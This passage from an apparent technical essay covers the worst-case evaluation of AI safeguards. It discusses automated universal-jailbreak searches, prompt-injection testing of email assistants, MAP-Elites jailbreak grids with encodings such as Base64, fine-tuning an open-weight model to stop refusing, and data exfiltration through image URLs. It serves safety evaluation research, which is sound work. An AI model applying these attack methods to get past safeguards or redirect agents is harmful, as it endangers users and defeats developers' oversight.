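OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many forbidden requests. The search used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on A100 GPUs. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the success rate fell to zero.

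That zero applies to a jailbreak that OpenAI had already studied and fixed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

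Unlike the public, the institute's testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the labels it gave their messages. Outsiders would probably need longer to find the same attacks. But OpenAI could study its own model and safeguards with a very large amount of computing power, and its search still missed attacks that others found. Neither the amount of computing nor the final result of zero was a good guide to how many attacks remained.

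### What newer system cards test

Fixed tests of prompt injection have become too easy to show differences between the latest models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had perfect scores on OpenAI's collection of known attacks through connected services such as email. Yet GPT-Red could beat nearly every model it trained against, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since dropped the connected-services test and a similar one for search and function calls. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both as saturated.

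OpenAI repeated the GPT-Red tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The success rate of indirect prompt injections, averaged over queries to the defender, fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18. At that rate, an attacker would still have an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent queries. Astra's training also relied on the GPT-Red approach, so it is again hard to tell how much of the improvement would hold against a different kind of attacker.

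The jailbreak tests address the problem of familiar attackers more directly. In a static test, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In a second test, OpenAI used attackers that had played no part in Astra's training and could respond to its answers over several turns. OpenAI describes them as quite different from the attackers it trained on, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This is stronger evidence of general robustness than a low score for GPT-Red, because a model that had only learned to recognise GPT-Red's style would have had little advantage against these attackers.

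OpenAI calls its measure in the second test the "worst-case defender success rate". For a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving harmful help in all *n*. This is stricter than an average. A model that gives harmful help in one of 20 attempts at a scenario has an average success rate of 95 percent, but it scores zero on that scenario with a budget of 20. However, "worst case" means only the worst result among the attempts that OpenAI's chosen attackers made.

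## Does a population of attackers come closer to the worst case?

An evaluator who doubts that one trained attacker has found the worst attack can train several. Suppose that three attackers succeed against the email assistant in 5, 5 and 60 percent of attempts, and that every success does the same harm. The average, 23 percent, is the success rate of an opponent who picks one of the three at random. But anyone who copies the third attacker will succeed 60 percent of the time, so the worst case is at least 60 percent. Training more weak attackers would also lower the average without making the assistant any safer. With seventeen more at 5 percent, it would fall to about 8 percent.

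The highest score can't fall when the evaluator adds an attacker, so it is the better number to report. However, the top score in a large group is partly luck. If twenty attackers all have a true success rate of 5 percent and each makes 100 attempts, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one will score 9 percent or more. The evaluator can remove this bias by running new trials with the top-scoring attacker and reporting only those results.

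If the three rates are shares of test inboxes, the evaluator can also calculate the share that at least one attacker broke into, which is between 60 and 70 percent, depending on how much the successes overlap. This is the success rate of an opponent who knows all three methods and has enough attempts to use them.

An attacker that looks weak at first may turn out to be the most dangerous one for a particular system. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a program that divides its attempts among several attack strategies, and reports its results against five anonymous models in a tournament. One strategy, Red-DAT, succeeded in 66.7 percent of 48 attempts against one model, 28.5 percent of 49 against another, and 8.3 percent of 12 against a third. The program didn't use Red-DAT against the other two. The paper says the program excluded the strategy for some models because of poor early results, so nobody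 knows how well it would have done against them.

Martin and Sandholm use the maximum during training. One of their methods keeps several candidate best responses to a player and trains the player against whichever candidate does best. In some games, one candidate was always the best, so training adjusted only that one and the others never improved. They solved this by training every candidate, with more weight on the better ones. In a group of three, the best gets three times the weight of the worst.

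### Building a population with double oracle

Game theorists have a systematic way to decide which strategy to add next. In their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace it to the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003. Each of the two players has an oracle, a procedure that returns a best response.

1. Give each player a short list of strategies.
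2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists.
3. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy.
4. If a response wins more than the player's current strategy does, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The table shows what happens in rock-paper-scissors if both players start with only rock and a win is worth one point.

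| Round | Strategies on each list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better | 0 |

In the second round, both players choose paper because it beats rock, the only other strategy on their lists. Scissors beats paper, so the algorithm adds scissors. Once all three strategies are available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy beats that mixture on average, so the algorithm stops at perfect play.

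The lists have to keep the old strategies. If each player switched to the best response to only the opponent's latest strategy, the players would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that rock-paper-scissors is a bad case for double oracle, because the algorithm has to list every strategy in the game. In many games, a few strategies are enough for an equilibrium, but Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that the number of rounds the algorithm needs can grow exponentially in some games played over several moves.

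Lanctot and colleagues extended the algorithm to games too large for exact best responses, and called their version policy-space response oracles. In each round, the program uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from the current mixture. It then simulates games between the new policy and the existing ones, records the average results in a table, and calculates the next mixture from it.

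The next mixture doesn't have to be an equilibrium. In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives rock no weight, so a policy trained against it never faces rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy on the list at least a small chance of being the training opponent, which makes the new policy less likely to fail against a strategy that the equilibrium leaves out.

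### When the learner misses scissors

Now suppose that the learner can't find scissors, perhaps because its network has outputs only for rock and paper. In the second round, it looks for a way to beat paper. Paper ties and rock loses, so it finds no better response. The method stops at "always paper" with an estimated exploitability of zero. But paper always loses to scissors, so the true exploitability is one point per round, the same as for the "always rock" strategy it started with.

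The method's guarantee doesn't cover this case. Bighashdel and colleagues state that, in games with finitely many strategies, the method eventually reaches an equilibrium if the learner has some chance of finding a better response whenever one exists. A learner that can't express scissors doesn't meet this condition, however many rounds it gets. A learner that finds scissors in one training run out of a hundred does meet it, but an evaluator who stops after ten runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing scissors.

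When a limited search finds no improvement for either player, some researchers call the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues say the term means "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

Even where the guarantee applies, it may not help much within a realistic budget. Rudolph and colleagues compared training methods across 7,000 runs in five games for which they could compute exploitability exactly. Policy-space response oracles produced players that were no less exploitable than those from simpler, carefully tuned reinforcement learning methods.

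A safety test usually has a frozen system on one side, so that side has only one strategy. An exact best response to it would give the worst case in a single step, and the evaluator would need no population. Extra attackers help because training is imperfect, but only if they miss different things. Training the same program ten times with different random numbers protects against an unlucky search, but all ten attackers will miss any strategy the program can't represent.

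### Training a system against several attackers

Developers also use populations of attackers to make a system more robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an attacker pushes it, like a wind, from the north or south. If a single attacker always pushes from the north, the robot learns to lean that way and may fall when the pushing stops. If different attackers push from different sides, the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

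Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The attacker receives the same observations as the robot's controller and adds its own commands to the controller's. Its strongest command is a quarter as strong as the controller's strongest. At the start of each practice run, the training program picks one attacker at random from the population. The attackers start with different random parameters, but training doesn't reward them for behaving differently from one another. The total amount of practice is the same for every population size, so each attacker in a larger population gets less.

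The researchers then swapped attackers between training runs. Controllers trained against a single attacker earned high rewards against that attacker but did very badly against the attackers from other runs. The score a developer would see at the end of training was therefore misleading. It is also unsurprising when a language model scores well against the attacker it trained with. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together, and describes the defender's relative robustness to that attacker as expected.

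Controllers trained against three attackers generally held up when tested against the three attackers from another run. But each score is an average over those three attackers, so one could have done much more damage than the average suggests. The attackers had also never trained against the controllers they faced, so the swap tested whether their attacks transfer to new controllers. In Go, KataGo similarly withstood old attackers but then lost to new ones trained against it.

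Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in the groups of three might simply have been weaker. As further evidence, they tested the controllers in eight unfamiliar simulations with altered friction on different body parts. The table shows the average reward.

| Robot | No attacker in training | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
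| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of attackers helped Hopper a lot and HalfCheetah somewhat, but Ant did about equally well with one, three or five attackers. The researchers tried up to eleven attackers for Hopper, and the benefit peaked at around three. They suspect that attackers in larger populations got too little practice to be useful opponents. These results are good evidence that the controllers cope better with unfamiliar conditions. They don't show what a new attacker could do, because nobody chose the friction settings to defeat a particular controller.

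Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the harder case by training new attackers against the finished systems. They gave every member of the population as much practice as the system itself, and used much larger populations as a result. In their first game, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. New attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to beat systems that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. They needed almost twice as much training to beat systems trained with 80 opponents, but training those systems took 81 times as much computing power as self-play.

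Czempin and Gleave let the attackers train for 50 million steps, and the attackers still eventually outperformed the population-trained systems on average. Against the self-play systems, the attackers' average score started to fall after about 20 million steps, so an evaluator who looked only at final scores would have concluded that self-play was safer. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacker training is less stable against self-play systems, which would mean that the attackers had lost an ability they once had. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by saving copies of each attacker throughout training and reporting the best one.

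In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other must infer it from the first player's behaviour. Training against 2 opponents made the second player much more robust, and training against 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has only a few broad strategies. If they are right, the number of attackers a developer needs to train against depends on how many kinds of attack are possible, and nobody knows that for an email assistant.

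All the opponents in a population had the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random starting parameters. The new attackers used the same learning algorithm as these opponents. Czempin and Gleave argue that a new attacker will probably resemble one of the opponents because it learns in a similar way. This is a reason to expect the defence to work against attackers trained this way, but not against someone like the Go expert, who worked out an attack by studying games. They also say that other attack methods might succeed where theirs struggled. They expect the defence to stop many attackers with few resources, especially if the operator limits how often anyone can query the system, but they don't expect it to stop a nation state.

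### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Random starting points don't guarantee variety. Tava found that language-model attackers can become less varied even as they succeed more often, and Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders partly to prevent this. Quality-diversity search maintains variety by dividing attacks into kinds and keeping the best one found of each kind. If the best fake invoice works 60 percent of the time and the best calendar invitation works 50 percent, it keeps both.

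*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used a quality-diversity method called MAP-Elites to search for jailbreaks in four generations of Google's Gemma models. The program has a grid of 288 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. One cell might hold role-play attacks that ask for help with cybercrime in ordinary text, and another might hold the same kind of request in Base64, which writes text as an unfamiliar string of characters. The program creates new attacks by altering and combining old ones, sends them to the target, and has another language model score the answers. A new attack replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. Mitra ran three searches for each model, each with 200 rounds of 50 attacks.

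The table gives the share of the attacks in the final grid that got a harmful answer, averaged over the three searches.

| Type of harm | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

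The top row is an average over kinds of attack, so it has the same problem as the 23 percent for the three attackers. Gemma 4 has the lowest overall rate, but it produced misinformation far more often than Gemma 1 or Gemma 2. The average also depends on how the evaluator divides the grid. Splitting a well-defended type of harm into more cells would lower the overall rate without changing the model.

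Mitra also replayed the attacks from each grid against the other generations. Only 1.4 to 7.9 percent got a harmful answer. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4 percent of the time against Gemma 4, compared with 12.3 percent for attacks developed against Gemma 4 itself. A developer who tested Gemma 4 only with the attacks that had worked on its predecessor would have missed most of what a new search found. Some of the drop may arise because the search keeps the attacks that the grader scored highly, including any that it scored wrongly. A larger grading model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked.

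The three searches sometimes gave very different results for the same model. For requests to reproduce copyrighted material, the success rates against Gemma 4 were 2.8, 69.4 and 2.8 percent. An evaluator who ran only one of these searches would have had a two-in-three chance of getting the low number. The grid made the program look for copyright attacks every time, but didn't ensure that it found good ones. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every search, but with only three searches per model, Mitra doesn't claim that the differences between generations are statistically significant.

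Variety also needs to be combined with a search that learns. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) started with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. An attacker that combined these at random succeeded in 8.8 percent of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B. When a small network learned from earlier results which combinations to try, the rate rose to 45 percent. With a setting that made the network explore more widely, the rate was 15.5 percent. The random attacks were varied, but their success rate badly understated what someone could do with the same material.

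### Estimating what every attacker missed

The results from several attackers can also give a rough idea of how many failures remain. Suppose that one attacker finds 12 failures in the email assistant and a second finds 10, with 3 in common. The second attacker found a quarter of the first one's failures. If it also found a quarter of all the failures that exist, its 10 imply a total of 40. In general, the estimate is

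*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two attackers found and *m* is the number they have in common. Together, the attackers found 19 different failures, so about 21 would remain.

Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals, for example by marking frogs in a pond and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested using it to estimate the number of undiscovered flaws in software. Geer recommends a version that is more accurate for small samples,

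*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

which gives about 35 here. With so few failures in common, either figure is very uncertain. An overlap of 2 would have raised the simple estimate to 60, and an overlap of 5 would have lowered it to 24.

The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find and that the attackers search independently. Attackers with similar habits find the same failures more often than chance would predict, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the assistant has 40 failures, and each attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 5 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, two attackers find 11 failures each and have about 5 in common, so the estimate is about 24 instead of 40.

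The size of the error depends on how closely the attackers' abilities match. If *p* and *q* are the average chances that the two attackers find a failure, then in a large sample the estimate is roughly

true total × *pq* / (*pq* + *C*).

*C* is the covariance, which is positive when failures that are easy for one attacker tend to be easy for the other. In the example, *pq* is about 0.076 and *C* is about 0.051, so the estimate is 60 percent of the true total. If the attackers have opposite specialities, *C* is negative and the estimate is too high.

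Failures that neither attacker can find don't affect the counts. If both attackers write only invoices, the assistant could have a thousand failures involving calendar invitations and the estimate would be the same. Language models can have sharp gaps like this. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a paper from a company that sells security software, compared models with the company's own scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 matched all of the scanner's findings for some types of flaw, such as SQL injection, and none for others, such as insecure data transport. The scanner isn't a perfect reference, but two attackers with those gaps would agree on the SQL flaws, and their counts wouldn't reveal the others.

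*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly the method can fail without warning. Theodoro used three incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them, and compared the estimates with a complete record. When the simulated losses were independent, about 95 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true number. Theodoro then made the other logs lose more of the actions that one log could never record. When that loss was raised by a fifth, only 19 percent of the intervals contained the true number, and the intervals were barely wider than before.

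The accuracy of the intervals also depended on how records were matched. When Theodoro matched records by what the action did, different actions with the same effect were counted as one. In one set of tests, the intervals then contained the true number only 40 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when each action had an exact identifier. Failures of an email assistant have no such identifiers. Two fake invitations with different wording could count as one failure or two, and counting them as one can create an overlap that lowers the estimate.

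Geer advises using three or more independent testers. A third attacker lets the evaluator check for some kinds of dependence, such as two attackers sharing habits that the third doesn't have. But the estimate still needs an assumption about what all three missed, and the data can't test it. So a large estimate is more informative than a small one. If similar attackers still leave an estimated 21 failures undiscovered, the search is probably far from finished. An estimate near zero could mean that the assistant has few failures left or that every attacker misses the same ones. The estimate also counts failures without measuring their harm, and even one undiscovered failure could let an email make the assistant forward someone's tax documents.

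## What would justify a worst-case claim in a safety evaluation?

One attacker's score is only a lower bound on the worst case, so a developer needs further premises to claim that nobody could do much more harm. The usual argument relies on three, which developers seldom state.

1. Access: the evaluator's attacker has at least the powers of any real opponent.
2. Skill: it uses those powers nearly as well as possible.
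3. Resemblance: the system and its surroundings behave in the test as they will in use.

If all three are true, no real opponent will do much more harm than the evaluator measured. Let *Ĥ*(*t*) be the measured harm and *s* an allowance for chance in a limited number of trials. Let ε be the most that the attacker could have fallen short of the best possible attack, and η the most that harm could rise when the system goes into use. Then

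worst case in use ≤ *Ĥ*(*t*) + *s* + ε + η.

If an attacker succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, and the evaluator can show that *s* is at most 1 percentage point, ε at most 4 and η at most 3, then no opponent succeeds in more than 2 + 1 + 4 + 3 = 10 percent of attempts. The evaluator can estimate *s* with ordinary statistics. Limiting ε is usually the difficult part, and without that limit the evaluator can't put a limit on the sum.

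### What each premise needs

To support the access premise, an evaluation must define in writing the class of attackers it covers and compare each of their powers with those of the test attacker. The choice of test also assumes something about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways of evaluating misuse: automated tests, attacks by experts, and trials that compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Automated tests are easy to repeat but poorly represent someone who works with a model over many exchanges. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, a test that only sends the model messages doesn't meet the access premise, because real attackers can retrain the model.

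To support the resemblance premise, evaluators need to test the whole product. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, current evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, since the safeguards can differ.

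For a worst-case claim, it matters less whether the evaluator's attacks resemble ordinary messages, because the opponent chooses the messages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The collected prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That is a serious problem for estimating how often ordinary users will see a failure, but Kaur notes that the prompts could still be close to real attacks.

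Readers often can't calculate even *s* from published results. Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials in nine safety documents from AI developers. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave 4 failures among 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't tell what share of the responses was harmful.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

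The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises that each require finding a hidden piece of text.

The biology training had large effects on some tests. On questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The hacking version improved by less than the margin of error on professional-level exercises and made no progress in simulated company networks without hints.

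OpenAI justified the release by comparing these results with those of its o3 model, which it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on everything except one biology test, where it was a point ahead. OpenAI argued that if a well-funded attacker using its best methods can't make gpt-oss more capable than o3, outsiders are unlikely to reach the High level.

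The access premise is well supported here, at least for attackers in 2025. OpenAI let its attackers change the parameters and gave them better training tools than most outsiders have. But nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so the attacker class also includes people using tools developed later.

Some evidence also supports the skill premise. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, including training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. In the failed attempts they examined, the model often managed its time badly or abandoned promising approaches, which suggests that it lacked general ability rather than hacking practice.

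They say they may still have fallen short of the worst case because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker could also improve the results by making repeated attempts. They estimate that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional exercises if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries is feasible for someone searching public code in private but risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

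The comparison with o3 settles the matter only if ε is smaller than the distance between the retrained model and the High level. Nobody has measured that distance, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The study is good evidence that retraining with 2025 methods would have added little risk. It provides an estimate, as its title says, but an upper bound would have needed more evidence.

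### From red-team effort to real misuse

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm will follow. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their safety case is for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

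The developer pays skilled people to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes them. The recorded time then goes into a model of real attempts. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

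*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The safeguards change *p*. If a novice needs *r* answers and would use *Q* per day with an unprotected assistant, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. Getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The risk the assistant adds is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

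Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of success if the novice persists long enough. A novice needs 300 days without the assistant and 100 days with an unprotected assistant. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 150 days, for a total of 250. Suppose also that 2 percent of novices would persist for 300 days, 4 percent for 250 and 20 percent for 100. The expected number of successes a year is then 0.1 without the assistant, 0.2 with the protected one and 1 with the unprotected one. The safeguards therefore reduce the risk added by the assistant from 0.9 successes a year to 0.1.

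All of this depends on the 150-day figure. If someone finds a jailbreak that takes 5 days, and 19 percent of novices would persist for 105 days, the added risk rises to 0.85. This is a realistic worry because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours.

Clymer and colleagues support the skill premise by requiring red-team members to be more competent, on average, than individual novices. They would recruit people with a record of evading safeguards, pay bonuses for success, drop weak performers and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. Comparing averages is reasonable if every novice works alone, because the case concerns expected damage over many attempts, but not if one talented person posts a jailbreak online that every novice can copy.

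They anticipate this. In their answer, the developer keeps the red team working after release, buys jailbreaks on black markets and promises to fix a dangerous deployment within a month. They then simulate a sudden, total failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices need a long time to carry out an attack. So the developer must notice a serious jailbreak within about two months of its appearance, which leaves one month for the repair, but the red team doesn't have to find the best attack before release.

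This plan could fail if someone keeps a jailbreak secret, or if harm happens too quickly for the developer to respond. Clymer and colleagues say they have no answer yet for the second problem. An email assistant that forwards tax documents is an example, since the damage takes seconds. Clymer and colleagues also call their risk model a toy with very uncertain inputs. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible path and mentions alternatives, such as arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm.

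### Official guidance

The safety case builds on *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which AISI published in February 2025. AISI asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can come from red teams, stored attacks or automated attackers, and AISI wants outsiders to gather or review it. These steps cover access well, but they leave the central judgement about skill, how good an attacker has to be, to the developer and its reviewers.

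By late November 2026, AISI's list of research on safeguards did not include a revised edition. The nearest official successor is *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), issued in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance includes advice on repeatedly improving the methods used to bring out a model's abilities. This is directly relevant to the skill premise, but the guidance covers only automated tests of language models. Singapore's institute separately published advice on testing whole systems in realistic environments, which is relevant to resemblance.

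### Checking the attacker

Since nobody can observe ε directly, evaluators have to test the attacker as well as the system, for example by planting weaknesses for it to find. The evaluator makes ten copies of the email assistant and alters each to obey one kind of hostile instruction, such as any placed in the location field of a calendar invitation. The attacker then trains against each copy without knowing what to look for. If it finds nine of the ten, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the attacker finds at least 61 percent of weaknesses like these.

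Kaur calls for a test of this kind, using a model known to have the dangerous ability, and says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The attacker also has to be tested on systems that are acceptably safe. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable systems, perhaps because the grader marks attacks as successful too readily, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

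In Kaur's calculation, three failed campaigns of the better kind would divide the odds by 729. This assumes the campaigns are independent, but three runs of the same attacker will all miss any weakness that attacker is unable to find. Planted weaknesses don't fully solve this, because evaluators can plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of.

An evaluator could find the exact worst case in a small version of the problem by limiting messages to four sentences, each chosen from a list of ten, and trying all 10,000 combinations on the assistant. If the worst message succeeds 40 percent of the time and the attacker's best succeeds 38 percent of the time, the attacker has come close to the worst case. An attacker that does badly on this test will probably do badly on free text, but one that does well may still fail at full scale, as learned attackers did in poker.

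Repeating the training shows how much the result depends on luck. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a weakness, three runs all miss it about 30 percent of the time, and ten runs all miss it less than 2 percent of the time. Some runs should use a different training method or message format, to cover attacks that the first program can't write.

Evaluators should also plot the attacker's success against the computing power it uses. AISI reports that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes its measured ability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. As with a training curve, if success is still rising at the highest limit tested, that is a clear warning that the evaluation has understated the worst case. A flat curve is only weak evidence that the attacker has reached it.

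After any change to the defences, the attacker has to train again, as it did in the Go experiments. Clymer and colleagues add that, apart from routine repairs, the developer should not train the safeguards on the red team's own queries, because the safeguards may learn that team's habits and look stronger than they are.

Human testers can find kinds of attack that no program was built to write. They should get a full description of the defences, as the program that attacked MELON did. Clymer and colleagues consider going further and giving testers the correct answer to each harmful request, so that the testers can see where the model's answer is wrong and adjust their approach.

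Public contests bring in many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since helped run such a contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests as a unique way to see how systems hold up under pressure. But the number of attempts can overstate how much testing was done. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial.

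Evaluators can place some trust in an attacker that passes all these checks, but it could still miss a kind of attack that none of them imagined. A firm upper limit therefore has to come from a method that doesn't depend on finding the best attack.

### Exhaustive search and formal verification

The simplest such method is to try every possible input. If an assistant accepts only a form with five fields and 20 options in each, there are 3.2 million possible forms, which 37 machines could test in about a day at one test per second each. If the assistant's behaviour is partly random, each form needs many runs, and the result is statistical rather than certain. Exhaustive search also requires that the form be the only way to give the assistant input. It is infeasible for free text, since even a ten-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰ possible versions.

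Formal verification replaces individual tests with a proof that covers a range of inputs. For example, if one unit of a neural network computes 2*x* − *y*, with *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A program can calculate such ranges for every layer in turn. If the final range contains only safe results, no input in the starting range can cause a failure.

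The calculated ranges are often too wide. If the program treats the two terms of *x* − *x* separately, it gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the proof fails even for a safe network. More exact methods divide the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

A proof also needs a precise definition of failure, such as an image classifier changing its answer. "The assistant misleads its owner" is not precise enough. Verification is much easier for the ordinary software around a model. For instance, a developer could prove that an email program rejects every address not on a list, whatever the model outputs.

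### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for classifiers too large to verify directly. The system classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A slightly altered input produces mostly the same noisy copies, so a small change can't shift the vote far.

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p* (more than one half), then the answer can't change unless the attacker alters the input by at least

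σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds for every attacker, including one who knows everything about the classifier, but it covers only small changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.003, less than one brightness step on an ordinary screen. The system also estimates *p* from samples, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Even when the guarantee holds, it means only that small changes won't alter the classifier's answer, and that answer may be incorrect.

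Similar methods for text can provide a guarantee against an attacker who adds or replaces a few words. But someone who emails an assistant can write the entire message, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the attacks that matter.

### Limits on what a compromised system can do

Designers can also assume that the attacker will take control of the model, and restrict what the model can do. If a separate program limits an assistant's spending to $50 a day, the worst financial loss is $50 a day. The evaluator can make that claim without knowing anything about the best prompt injection.

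The limit holds only if the program that enforces it works correctly and the attacker can't change the program's settings. The designer also has to think of every route to the harm. An assistant that can't send email to strangers might still leak a document by loading an image from a web address that contains the document's text. If the design relies on the owner to approve unusual actions, an owner who approves everything provides no protection. Restrictions also make the assistant less useful, since one that can't write to new addresses can't answer a new customer.

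### An email agent, evaluated

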